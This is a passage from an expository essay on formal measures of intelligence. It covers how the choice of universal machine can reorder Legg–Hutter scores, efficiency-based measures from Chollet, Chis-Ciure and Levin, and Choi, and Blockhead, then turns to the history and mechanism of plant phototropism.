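| Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

On the first machine, A scores 0.45 + 0.125 + 0.0125 = 0.5875 and B scores 0.05 + 0.125 + 0.1125 = 0.2875. On the second machine, A scores 0.2875 and B scores 0.5875. All other environments together have a weight of at most 1/8, so they cannot close a gap of 0.3. The agents are the same in both cases, and no program's length differs by more than two bits between the machines.

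Mathematicians who use Kolmogorov complexity for other purposes seldom worry about which universal machine defines it, because of the invariance theorem. One universal machine can run another's programs using a translator program of some fixed length *c*, so complexity on the first machine is at most *c* bits higher than on the second, whatever is being described. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states the theorem and then fixes one machine as the standard. For a file with a complexity of a million bits, a difference of 10 bits hardly matters. It matters little in prediction either. An ideal predictor's total number of mistakes is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity, so 10 more bits allow only a few more mistakes, even if the sequence never ends.

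The theorem does not help with intelligence scores, because each environment is weighted by 2^(−*K*), so adding 10 bits to its program divides its weight by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If every program became 10 bits longer, all scores would shrink by this factor and the ranking would stay the same, so only the unit would be arbitrary. But a new machine can lengthen some programs and shorten others, which can change the ranking. If an environment's program grows from 5 bits to 15, its weight falls from 1/32 to 1/32,768. Since values run only from 0 to 1, an agent that excels there cannot make up for the lost weight by doing even better.

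Recent work suggests that the theorem gives less protection, even in prediction, when the predictor is imperfect. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) studied a system that learns to predict under one set of weights and then faces new weights, with no environment's weight growing by more than a factor of *C*. They proved that the extra error is at most proportional to log₂*C* + *C*η, where η is how far the system falls short of the ideal predictor, in bits. With a 10-bit translator, *C* can be about 1,000, so if η is 0.01, both terms are about 10. With a 20-bit translator and the same η, the first term rises only to 20, but the second can exceed 10,000.

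### Rigged machines

If the machine is badly chosen, a single environment can determine nearly the whole score. Hibbard proved this in 2009 in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*. His construction modifies an ordinary universal machine to favour one environment, say chess. The new machine runs chess when it receives the one-bit program "1", and runs an ordinary program only if eleven zeros come before it. It is still universal because it can run everything the original could. Chess has a weight of 1/2, and all the other environments together have at most 1/2,048, so an agent's score is half its value at chess plus at most 0.0005.

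On this machine, Deep Blue would easily outrank the table-keeping program. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, explains why no single environment can be a good measure of intelligence. If nothing in the environment happens by chance, for every agent there is another that earns the same reward by playing back a fixed list of actions and ignoring its surroundings.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, went further and showed how to move AIXI to the bottom of the scale. Their simplest construction is an environment in which the first action determines all later rewards. One action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever, and another leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. They discount later rewards to keep values between 0 and 1. If this environment has a weight of 0.999, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001.

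We only need to know AIXI's first action to build a measure that makes it look stupid. We give a weight of 1 − ε, where ε is as small as we like, to an environment that permanently gives zero reward to any agent that starts with this action and maximum reward to all others. AIXI then scores at most ε, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 1 − ε. As Hibbard (2015) also notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, AIXI is the best possible agent only if the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI.

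We can also keep the measure and change the machine on which AIXI relies. For any policy that a computer could carry out, however silly, we can define an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of all environments while the agent follows the policy, but sends the agent to hell the first time it deviates. Leike and Hutter give this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2. Both make the same predictions while AIXI follows the policy, so AIXI can't find out whether hell is real, or lower the probability it assigns to it, without deviating.

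The expected reward for disobeying is at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099 if ε is 0.01. AIXI therefore obeys whenever it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01. Leike and Hutter call such a starting set of weights a dogmatic prior because it can make AIXI follow any dogma.

If the dogma is a policy that earns almost the least reward possible, AIXI scores near the minimum on an ordinary measure. If the dogma is "do nothing", AIXI does nothing until so late that the remaining rewards hardly count. But AIXI always has the highest score on its own machine, so an agent that does nothing must score almost as high there. The same argument works for every policy that a computer could carry out, including "grow toward the brighter side", so on some universal machine the seedling's policy scores almost as high as any policy can.

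Leike and Hutter proved that when all computable environments are included, no agent does better than another in some environments without doing worse in others, so the weights affect the ranking. At the point where two agents first act differently, one environment can reward the first agent's choice forever and punish the second's, and another can do the opposite. Giving either environment enough weight decides which agent ranks higher. For any two agents that ever act differently while rewards still count, the first therefore ranks higher under some universal machines and the second under others. If all universal machines are equally acceptable, the ranking is completely arbitrary.

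### Ways of choosing a machine

Perhaps we can avoid this problem by choosing a less contrived machine. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the machine's complexity, and Hibbard mentions picking the universal machine with the fewest internal states. Such limits would exclude the chess machine, which has to contain the rules of chess. They might not exclude a machine that favours doing nothing, since doing nothing and the punishment for doing anything else are both simple to describe. The number of states also depends on the kind of machine, because a Turing machine can have fewer states if it has more symbols.

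Markus Müller tried in 2010 to find a choice of universal machine that did not depend on taste. He considered moving at random from one machine to another, with moves more likely where the translator between them is short. If the share of time spent on each machine settled in the long run, the machines with large shares would be natural choices. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because no stable set of shares exists.

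Averaging over all the machines does not remove the choice either. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) studied predictors that combine the predictions of every universal machine, each with some weight. He proved that every such average is equivalent to the predictor of a single universal machine, and every universal machine's predictor is equivalent to some average. We would therefore have to choose weights instead of a machine. Young's averages can at least learn, since their average error per sequence, compared with perfect knowledge of the source, shrinks to zero as data from one source accumulate, whatever the starting weights. We could similarly fit the weights of an intelligence measure to data from our own world, but it would then measure success in worlds like ours and would no longer be universal.

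Some theorists are content to settle the choice of machine by convention. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* recommends that everyone agree on a "Schelling point", an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too. People could still write programs in any language by adding a translator. *Realism about the external world* (2026) instead relies only on predictions that hold for every universal machine. Both approaches suit theories in which a change of machine makes only a limited difference. For intelligence scores, a convention could produce agreement but would give us no reason to believe the ranking, while relying only on what holds for every machine would leave us without a ranking.

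Another idea is to accept a machine only if short translators connect it with an ordinary one in both directions. Leike and Hutter calculated how long the translators would be for their own bad machines. One of these machines scrambles an agent's first *m* actions so that all policies score the same, much as in the no-free-lunch theorem. Ordinary programs need *m* extra bits to run on it, so the rule would easily exclude it for an agent that runs for a million steps.

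The dogmatic machine is much harder to exclude. Ordinary programs need only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits to run on it, which is 10 bits if ε is 1/1,000. The program that simulates it on an ordinary machine has a length that depends, apart from a fixed number of bits, on the complexity of the policy, and "do nothing" is very simple. A limit of less than 10 bits would exclude the dogmatic machine, but it would also exclude most ordinary programming languages, since an interpreter for one language written in another is usually far longer than that. The rule also requires us to say which machine is the ordinary one, which was the original problem.

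*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (Özkural, 2015) proposes replacing the reference machine with physics. The complexity of a message is the volume of the smallest physical device that can emit it, and a device of volume *v* has a weight proportional to *e*^(−λ*v*). The laws of physics are the same for everyone, so this removes one source of arbitrariness. However, Özkural also offers six other versions based on energy or on action, which is energy multiplied by time, and they need not agree with each other. The value of λ is also unsettled. Özkural considers 1 unbiased but says a smaller value may be better for physical reasons. If two devices differ by 10 units of volume, the smaller has about 22,000 times the weight of the larger when λ is 1, but only 2.7 times when λ is 0.1. Physics is also a very low-level language for everyday problems, so a system would need a memory full of prior knowledge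 to solve them, and somebody would have to choose that knowledge.

A machine could instead resemble the world at a more familiar level. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, imagine one with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. Hibbard suggests an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, since people use such languages for their best predictions of the physical world. This would give the weights a justification, because they would roughly reflect how likely each challenge is in reality. But a desert ant and a chess player face very different challenges in the same reality, so we would still have to decide whose challenges to count.

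Legg and Veness also tested how much the choice of machine matters in practice. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight commands, and ran each one as an environment. Long programs rarely come up, so simple environments count for more. They ran each program once with its normal rewards and once with the rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero. The other agents ranged from one that only tracks the average reward of each action to MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. In runs of 100,000 rounds, the agents came out in the expected order. The results were much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols from 5 to 2, 10 or 20, or swapped the positions of the reward and the observation.

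These were all small changes to one machine, which Legg and Veness describe as a single data point. They expect that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour agents that handle lists well, and that one resembling Prolog would favour agents that handle logical rules, but they tested neither. Several of their agents were also improved versions of others. An improved version will probably do better in most environments, so we can learn little about the weights from its lead. A harder test would compare agents with different strengths, like the nutcracker and the child. Even in this experiment, MC-AIXI ranked differently when the runs were shorter, because it learns slowly. Legg and Veness still call dependence on the reference machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure.

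### The influence of simple environments

Alexander's other objection would remain even if everyone agreed on a machine. He argues that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. The 100-bit figure must vary with the machine, since we could add 200 useless bits to every program without affecting the ranking. But Hibbard points out that on any machine, a finite number of environments determines the score to whatever accuracy we like. A few lucky moves in the simplest environments can give a less intelligent agent a lead that a more intelligent one cannot make up in the difficult ones. In the BF test, nearly 40 percent of the programs had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found the environments from programs of fewer than five symbols uninteresting, while many of those from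 programs of about 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to them.

The emphasis on simple environments comes from Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this use of the razor. Hibbard objects that the razor is a reason to prefer short programs as answers, whereas the programs in this measure are the questions. Longer programs pose harder questions, so arguably they should count for more.

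Legg and Hutter have a partial answer. A complex environment can be very easy, for example if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They also think an intelligent agent should favor simple explanations, which works on average only if simple environments have more weight. But this does not determine how much more. Only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so for the weights to have a finite total, they must eventually shrink as programs get longer. They could still rise at first and be largest for environments whose programs are about 1,000 bits long.

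Alexander proposes replacing the weighted sum with an election. Each environment counts as one vote for the agent that earns more reward in it, and an ultrafilter specifies which sets of environments are large enough to win. With a suitable ultrafilter, no finite set can win, so a few simple environments cannot decide the outcome. However, different ultrafilters can rank the same two agents differently, and mathematicians have proved that nobody can give an explicit example of a suitable one. Alexander therefore leaves the ultrafilter open, on the principle that an unavoidable arbitrary choice should be visible rather than built into the definition.

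## Measuring intelligence as efficiency

Legg and Hutter's measure depends only on how much reward an agent collects, so an agent with every good move built in would score as high as one that worked the moves out for itself. Several researchers have therefore tried to measure efficiency, by comparing what a system achieves with what it needs to do so. They disagree about whether to count the knowledge and practice behind a skill, the time a search takes, or the length of a complete description of the system.

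### Skill relative to knowledge and practice

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, and can probably learn other things too. *On the Measure of Intelligence* argues that we can't draw the same conclusion about a machine, because its makers can "buy" skill for it. They can build in knowledge. If an engineer writes a reply to every question a chatbot is likely to receive, the chatbot may do well, but only the engineer had to think. Makers can also supply huge amounts of practice. A program can store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and copy the move from the stored situation most like the present one. With enough examples it can master the game, yet it gets no better at handling anything unfamiliar.

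OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It played a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Chollet's formula therefore scores how efficiently a system acquires skills over a chosen scope of tasks. In slightly simplified notation, it is

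*I* = average over tasks of [*v* × Σ Pr(*C*) × *D*/(*P* + *E*)].

Here *v* is the value we place on doing the task at a required level of skill. *C* is one possible course of training that brings the system up to that level, and Pr(*C*) is the probability of that course. *P* is the relevant knowledge the system starts with (its priors), and *E* is the relevant information it receives in training. *D* is the difficulty of generalizing from the training to the task.

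All three quantities are fractions of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Suppose this program is 1,000 bits long and two learners each start with 200 bits of relevant knowledge, so *P* is 0.2 for both. Learner A receives 800 bits of relevant information in training, and 500 bits of the solution are in neither its starting knowledge nor the simplest program that fits its training. Its ratio is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. Learner B receives 600 bits, but its training is closer to the test, so only 300 bits of the solution are new. Its ratio is 0.3/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.375, so A counts as more intelligent.

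Generalization can be difficult even in small tasks. Suppose a learner is told that the number −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true, but it fails on the next number, −0.1, which is also true. A learner that remembers both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets this right, although its program is longer. The formula also penalizes slow learners. If one system learns everything useful from the first ten lessons and another needs a hundred, only the first ten count as experience for the faster one, even if it receives all hundred.

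Deep Blue would score close to zero because it could already play chess before any training, so it had almost nothing left to generalize. Chollet attributes the intelligence to the engineers who produced the program.

### Why the scope is human

The formula leaves open which tasks to include and how much to value each one. Chollet calls this choice entirely subjective and recommends tasks that matter to people. One of his reasons is that human intelligence, like physical fitness, is less general than it looks. Even the fittest person would die on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

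The no-free-lunch theorem implies that a useful measure has to favour some problems, but not that they have to be human ones. We could choose the tasks that a nutcracker faces and measure how efficiently birds, people and robots learn them. Chollet calls a human frame of reference necessary, because human tasks are the only ones we can assess properly at present. This is a good practical reason for anyone trying to build machines with human abilities, but it doesn't help us measure the intelligence of the seedling, which can't attempt those tasks.

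We also have to decide which inherited abilities count as prior knowledge. Chollet would count knowledge about the world, such as the assumption that objects don't vanish, but not inherited strategies for learning, which are part of the intelligence we want to measure. The line between them is partly subjective. The brain's machinery for navigating in two dimensions could be classed as either, and people would seem less intelligent if we counted it as knowledge. The formula doesn't make this distinction, because it treats anything in the starting system that shortens the solution as a prior.

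The choice of reference machine is a problem here too, because it can change *D*. In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) describes a task in which 1 bit of a 100-bit solution is new, so *D* is 0.01. If every program were a million bits longer in another universal language, *D* would be 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1.

Gurevich discusses only *D*, but the same change can reverse a ranking. *P* and *E* are based on differences between program lengths, so the extra million bits cancel out of their numerators. All three fractions have the same denominator, which cancels in the final ratio. Learner A's ratio becomes 1,000,500/1,000, or about 1,000, and learner B's becomes 1,000,300/800, or about 1,250, which puts B ahead. In Legg and Hutter's measure, the same change would affect only the unit.

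Nobody would choose a language with a million useless bits in every program, and Gurevich accepts that we could agree on one with little built-in information. But the program lengths would still be uncomputable, and no computer could estimate them all to within a fixed margin. Gurevich likes the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency and thinks it doesn't need this mathematics. When he asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about the definition, Valiant wanted to know what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to.

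### Counting moves

In practice, researchers must replace these quantities with something they can count. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats efficiency as fundamental to measuring intelligence and presents a planned test, ARC-AGI-3, as the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the finished test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Players face unfamiliar games without instructions and have to work out both the rules and the goal.

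If a typical person needs *h* moves to finish a level and an AI system needs *a*, the system scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a limit slightly above the human score. The designers squared the ratio to penalize inefficient play more heavily. This choice can decide which system wins. Suppose a person needs 10 moves on each of two equally important levels. One system takes 10 and 40 moves, and another takes 15 on each. Without squaring, the second system leads with an average of 67 percent to the first's 62.5. With squaring, the first leads by 53 percent to 44, even though it made 50 moves in total and the other made 30.

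The designers also chose to count only moves, so a system that makes few moves does well even if it calculates for an hour before each one. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that reducing data, time, computing power and risk to a single count is an opinionated choice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the separate objection that the ARC-AGI puzzles, used this way, may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

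### Search compared with chance

A human baseline is useless for an amoeba. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (2025), compare living things with chance instead, because a random search does not presuppose brains or human abilities. Their measure is

*K* = log₁₀(average cost of a random search / average cost of the agent's search).

A system with a *K* of 0 does no better than a random searcher, which picks among the possible moves without preference. Each additional point means the system searches ten times as efficiently. To calculate *K*, we first have to describe the problem space: the possible states, the moves between them, the resources each move uses, the moves that are physically impossible, what makes one state better than another, and how far ahead the system can look.

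Their simplest example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that crawls toward higher concentrations of a chemical called cyclic AMP. It has to travel about ten times its own length, or 100 micrometres (µm), to reach food. Without a chemical to follow, it wanders at random and spreads out at a rate *D* of 30 to 40 µm² per minute. Covering a distance *L* by random wandering takes a time of roughly *L*²/*D*, or 250 to 333 minutes (about 15,000 to 20,000 seconds) in this case. An amoeba that follows the chemical takes about 100 seconds. This makes it 150 to 200 times as efficient as random wandering, and its *K* is about 2.2.

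This is a rough figure. Chis-Ciure and Levin note that another common formula, *L*²/(2*D*), would reduce *K* to between 1.9 and 2. They also report that the amoeba pushes out a projection about 3 µm long roughly every 15 seconds. At that rate it would need about 500 seconds, rather than 100 seconds, to travel 100 µm, and *K* would be about 1.5. Because *K* is a logarithm, a fivefold error changes it by only 0.7.

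The choice of random search can matter much more. *Optimization of random search processes in the presence of an external bias* (2014) points out that on an endless line, a walker that moves like a speck jostled by water molecules takes, on average, an infinite time to reach its target. It always arrives eventually, but it sometimes wanders in the wrong direction for so long that the average has no limit. *K* is calculated from this average, so it would be infinite too. The amoeba's *K* is finite only because *L*²/*D* is a typical time, or an average for a walker in a limited space.

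Jostled motion is also not the only way to search blindly. *Exploring Dynamic Environments Using Stochastic Search Strategies* (2016) treats it as one of several search strategies, best under certain conditions, and not necessarily as a null model. A Lévy walk, which mixes many short moves with a few very long ones, can find scattered targets faster without any information about where they are. In such a case, an agent would have a lower *K* if it were compared with a Lévy walk instead of jostled motion, even though its behaviour would be the same.

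### The flatworm's ten genes

The other example in Chis-Ciure and Levin is a flatworm placed in water containing barium chloride, a poison its ancestors are unlikely to have met. In most worms, the head degenerates within three days. By day 37 they have grown a new head that tolerates barium, and the activity of about 2,700 of their genes has changed.

To estimate how long a random search would take, Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that the worm needs to change the right ten of these genes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes out of 2,700. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, they would need about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds to try them all. The worm takes 37 days, or about 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so *K* is about 21.

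The assumptions are deliberately cautious in one respect. Chis-Ciure and Levin could have counted combinations of all 138,026 known gene sequences, which would raise *K* to about 38. But nobody knows how many genes have to change. The same calculation gives a *K* of about 9 for five genes and 44 for twenty. (These and the other alternative figures for the worm are recalculations that do not appear in their paper.)

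The calculation also assumes that only one combination works, and that getting nine genes right is no better than getting none. If each correct change helped a little and the cells kept it, 100,000 cells could test all 2,700 genes one at a time in 30 hours. Ten rounds would take less than 13 days. This is faster than the worm, whose *K* would fall to about −0.5. Such a search is still only trial and error, although it is not completely blind because it keeps whatever helps. We can therefore conclude little about the worm from the figure of 21 until we know whether partial solutions help it.

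### A sinking bead

*K* can be high even without intelligence. The following calculation is not from Chis-Ciure and Levin, but it uses their method for the amoeba. A silica bead 1 µm across sinks 100 µm through still water. Without gravity, the bead would move only because water molecules hit it. Its diffusion coefficient is about 0.43 µm² per second, so it would need 100²/0.43, or about 23,000 seconds, to cover the distance. With gravity, it sinks at about 0.54 µm per second and arrives in 185 seconds. This makes it about 126 times as efficient as chance and gives it a *K* of 2.1, nearly the same as the amoeba's.

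A bead twice as wide sinks four times as fast and drifts half as fast, so its *K* is 3, well above the amoeba's. *K* also rises with distance, because covering ten times the distance takes ten times as long by steady movement but a hundred times as long by random wandering. Over a millimetre, the amoeba and the bead would both gain one point without searching any better.

Chis-Ciure and Levin could reply that the bead's baseline is wrong, because they require the random searcher to face the same constraints and costs as the agent. If gravity pulls on the bead, it must also pull on the random searcher. The searcher then sinks just as fast, so *K* is zero.

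This reduces the bead's *K* to zero, but the same reasoning could reduce the amoeba's to zero as well. The amoeba's crawl toward food also has physical causes, including the chemical sensors that steer its projections. A random searcher with all of these would crawl toward the food too. To get a *K* of 2, we have to let the random searcher crawl but not sense. This is reasonable because the sensors are part of the amoeba, while gravity is not part of the bead. But it means we have to decide what belongs to the agent before we can use the formula.

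They could also reply that the bead hasn't overcome any obstacles. Their definition of intelligence requires a system to reach its goals "despite unforeseen obstacles", an idea they connect with William James's description of intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means. If we put a small cup under the bead, it will settle in the cup and stay there. An amoeba that crawled out of the cup and went around it would be doing something the bead can't.

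This is a much better test, but the amoeba calculation includes no obstacles, so the amoeba's *K* of 2.2 is no evidence that it would pass. The flatworm did overcome an obstacle. Counting obstacles also brings back the problem of weighting tasks, because we have to choose which obstacles to include. A bead rolls off a sloping plate but can't leave a cup, so its score depends on how many plates and cups we put in its way.

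Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that *K* depends on the baseline. For a brain circuit with 10,000 neurons and a million connections, a random search could vary the strengths of the connections, the rates at which the neurons fire, or whole sequences of signals. Each choice shifts *K* by a constant, and they think it an advantage that people using the measure have to state their choice. A constant shift is harmless among systems that share a problem space, like moving the zero of a temperature scale. But amoebas moving through water and worms adjusting their genes search different spaces, so the shift may be 2 points for one and 20 for the other. The worm's higher *K*, 21 against the amoeba's 2.2, therefore doesn't show that it is the better searcher.

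### Outputs per bit of description

We could avoid both human and random baselines by comparing what a system can do with its own size. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calls this ratio intelligence density:

*I* = log₂*N*/*C*.

*N* is the number of independent outputs the system can give in response to different inputs, and *C* is the length in bits of a complete description of the system, including its data. Two outputs are independent if knowing one hardly shortens the description of the other. A river has a density of almost zero, because water flows downhill in much the same way on a 30-degree slope as on a 31-degree slope.

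Choi's main examples come from arithmetic. A lookup table for multiplying one-digit numbers has 100 entries of about 7 bits each. A table for numbers of up to two digits has 10,000 entries, and needs about 14 bits for each because the products are larger. We can instead keep the small table and add about 100 bits of rules for carrying digits, which gives an algorithm that multiplies numbers of any length.

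| System | *C* in bits | log₂*N* | Intelligence density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic gate (two inputs, one output) | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Table for one-digit numbers | 700 | 6.6 | 0.01 |
| Table for two-digit numbers | 140,000 | 13.3 | 0.0001 |
| Algorithm, two-digit numbers | 800 | 13.3 | 0.017 |
| Algorithm, 1,000-digit numbers | 800 | 6,644 | 8.3 |

The table for two-digit numbers covers a hundred times as many multiplications as the smaller one, but its density is about a hundred times lower. Choi allows only 7 bits per entry for the larger table and gives a density of 0.00005, which is still far lower than the small table's. The algorithm's density rises as the numbers get longer, because the same 800 bits produce more and more answers. Choi counts pairs of numbers, not different answers. Some pairs, such as 3 × 4 and 2 × 6, have the same product, so the small table contains only 37 different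 products, and counting those instead would lower its density from 0.0095 to 0.0074.

A logic gate, one of the simplest components in a computer, gives only two different outputs, yet it has a higher density than the multiplication algorithm until the numbers reach 31 digits. Much larger systems have even lower densities. Choi puts the size of the human brain at about 10¹⁴ bits. If a person could say any sequence of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, log₂*N* would be about 1,300, and the density would be about 10⁻¹¹. To match the gate, the person would need to produce sequences of almost two trillion words, each of which would take about 24,000 years to say at 150 words a minute.

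Choi answers that the criterion is how the density changes as the tasks get larger, not the density at any one size. A system *knows* a domain if the number of independent outputs grows without limit while the description stays the same length. The brain has a low density because it covers so many domains, but like the multiplication algorithm it can handle longer problems without getting bigger. It may need paper for the working, but Choi doesn't count paper as part of the system. A gate cannot handle larger problems at all. A circuit that adds two numbers can be extended to add longer ones, but it needs more parts for every extra digit, so its density stays about constant and, by this criterion, it doesn't know addition even though it calculates sums.

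Under this answer the brain qualifies as intelligent, but systems that qualify are no longer ranked. People, language models, chess programs and the 800-bit multiplication algorithm all belong to the same class of systems that know their domains. To rank them, Choi has to return to density at a fixed size, and then the specialized algorithm scores higher than the person. Choi regards Legg and Hutter's measure as a complement, because it covers how well a system copes with many environments.

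The class may also be too large. Choi says that a system whose density grew without limit, but which nobody would call intelligent, would count against the definition. A cliff that returns echoes seems to be such a system. Different shouts produce different echoes, and we can't predict one echo from another unless the shouts were related. Longer shouts allow more unrelated echoes, while the cliff stays the same size. Choi could say that the cliff knows how to echo and nothing else. But the criterion would then put echoing and multiplication in the same class, although only multiplication seems to take any intelligence.

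The value of *C* depends on the level at which we describe the system. Choi compares this to the way chemists describe matter as atoms while nuclear physicists describe it as protons and neutrons. For example, storing a neural network's numbers with 16 bits each instead of 32 doubles its density. This may do little harm if we describe every system at the same level, but nobody has shown which description of a brain is on the same level as the four-bit description of a gate. The choice of level does not affect whether density keeps growing, because multiplying *C* by a constant cannot stop the growth.

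### A machine that looks up every answer

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a giant table. It talks as sensibly as a person in any conversation short enough for the table to cover. Most people would deny that it is intelligent, but they could not justify this from its behaviour alone. It scores very differently on the three kinds of efficiency.

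Choi calculates Blockhead's density for conversations of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Its lookup table needs 10⁴⁰⁰ entries of about 1,300 bits each, so the density is about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could build the table. If conversations can have any length, the table would have to be infinite. Blockhead scores zero by Chollet's formula because it started with all the answers and had nothing to generalize.

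By contrast, Blockhead's *K* is enormous. If only one 100-word reply is acceptable, a searcher that tries replies at random needs about 10⁴⁰⁰ attempts, while Blockhead needs a single lookup, so its *K* is about 400. Even if 10¹⁰⁰ replies are acceptable, its *K* is about 300, far above the flatworm's 21. Chis-Ciure and Levin's measure counts only the resources used in the search, not those used to build the table. They could answer that an unforeseen obstacle, such as a conversation longer than 100 words, would defeat the machine. That would be a good reason for a low score, but the score would then depend on the obstacles we choose, not on the formula.

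Measuring efficiency therefore improves on counting success alone, because it can separate a system that learns or calculates from one that has the answers stored. But efficiency has to be measured against a reference point. For skill acquisition, this is a set of tasks and a line between knowledge and learning ability. For search, it is a way of moving at random, and for intelligence density it is a level of description. When the systems are alike, as with two learners that have the same priors and face the same tasks, people can often agree on the reference point, and it is then sensible to rank the systems by efficiency. Agreement is much harder for a seedling and a chess program, because they share neither tasks nor moves.

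## How a plant grows toward light

Before asking whether a seedling that bends toward a window is intelligent, we need to know how it bends. A seedling has no muscles, but it bends over several hours because one side of its stem grows faster than the other. Botanists call this phototropism, growth whose direction depends on the direction of light. Most shoots grow toward light, while mustard roots grow away from it.

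Skene (1946), in *The Thirty-Fourth Long Fox Memorial Lecture*, described tropisms as movements that an external stimulus triggers and whose direction depends on where the stimulus comes from. Biologists distinguish them from several other kinds of movement. In taxis, a whole organism travels toward or away from a stimulus, as an amoeba does when it crawls toward cyclic AMP. In kinesis, the stimulus changes how fast an organism moves or how often it turns, but does not steer it. Woodlice walk more in dry air than in damp air, so they collect in damp places without heading for them. In a nastic movement, the direction depends on the structure of the organ, so a Venus flytrap closes the same way wherever an insect touches it.

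The same plant can respond to light in more than one of these ways. *Plant movements* (Matton, Oskam and Pierik, 2026) contrasts phototropism with hyponasty, the raising of leaves in shade. When the tip of a leaf detects shade from other plants, the stalk grows faster on its underside and lifts the leaf. The stalk bends upward because of its own structure, not because one side receives more light.

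### From capped tips to a hormone

The ancient Greek botanist Theophrastus thought that plants bend toward the sun because its rays dry out the side they strike, according to *Light and gravity signals synergize in modulating plant development*. By the 19th century, botanists were looking for an effect of light on growth. Julius Sachs, the most famous plant physiologist in Europe, wrote in his textbook that light makes the cells it strikes grow longer, which would explain why mustard roots bend away from it. The article *Francis Darwin (1848–1925)* recounts how Darwin tested this idea in Sachs's laboratory by lighting mustard roots from all sides. The roots grew more slowly, so light could hardly be speeding up growth on the lit side.

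In 1880, Charles Darwin and his son Francis published experiments on where a grass seedling detects light. They used the coleoptile, the hollow sheath that protects the seedling's first leaf. As *Photoreceptors Regulate Plant Developmental Plasticity through Auxin* describes, they covered the tips of canary grass coleoptiles with tinfoil or glass tubes painted black. The lower part then bent less, even when light fell on it directly. The weight of the cap could not explain this. When the Darwins left a tiny slit in the paint, the coleoptile bent toward a weak light on the side with the slit, even with a bright light shining on its base from another direction. They concluded that "some influence is transmitted from the upper to the lower part".

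The Danish botanist Peter Boysen Jensen investigated this influence between 1910 and 1913. He cut the tips off oat coleoptiles and put them back with a thin layer of gelatin in between. When he lit the tips from one side, the coleoptiles still bent, so the influence could cross a gap in the living tissue. He then inserted thin pieces of mica, which chemicals cannot pass through. This prevented the bending only when the mica was on the shaded side. Boysen Jensen concluded that a substance travels down the shaded side and makes it grow faster. A few years later, Árpád Paál placed cut tips off-centre on their stumps in complete darkness. Each stump grew faster on the side under the tip and bent toward the other side. A coleoptile can therefore bend without light if more of the substance reaches one side.

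In 1926 the Dutch botanist Frits Went extracted the substance from the plant. He stood cut tips on small blocks of agar, a jelly, then removed the tips. When he put a block on one side of a tipless coleoptile, the coleoptile bent away from that side, as Paál's had. Plain agar had no such effect. The more tips Went had stood on a block, the more the coleoptile bent, up to a limit, so he could use the angle to measure the amount of substance. He also lit tips from one side, collected the substance from each half separately, and found that the shaded half released more. Botanists named the substance auxin, and chemists identified its main form in the 1930s.

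Went and Nikolai Cholodny, who had been studying how plants respond to gravity, independently proposed what is now called the Cholodny–Went model. Light from one side makes auxin move sideways to the shaded side, where the extra auxin makes cells grow longer. Light could also produce an uneven distribution in other ways, such as by destroying auxin on the lit side or stopping its production there, but there is now good evidence of sideways movement. *phot1 Inhibition of ABCB19 Primes Lateral Auxin Fluxes in the Shoot Apex* reports that auxin flows sideways in green seedlings lit from one side, even after researchers have removed the seed leaves.

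### From light to bending

Most recent work on phototropism uses *Arabidopsis*, a small relative of mustard. Its seedling stem is so thin that botanists long wondered how one side could be much darker than the other. *Lights, location, action* explains that air spaces between the cells scatter the light, so blue light weakens as it crosses the stem.

Proteins called phototropins, which sit at the cell membrane, detect the difference. Blue light activates them more strongly on the lit side. *Arabidopsis* has two, phot1 and phot2. *Phototropin 2 mediates daily cold priming to promote light responses in Arabidopsis* reports that mutant seedlings lacking both showed no phototropism after 12 hours of blue light.

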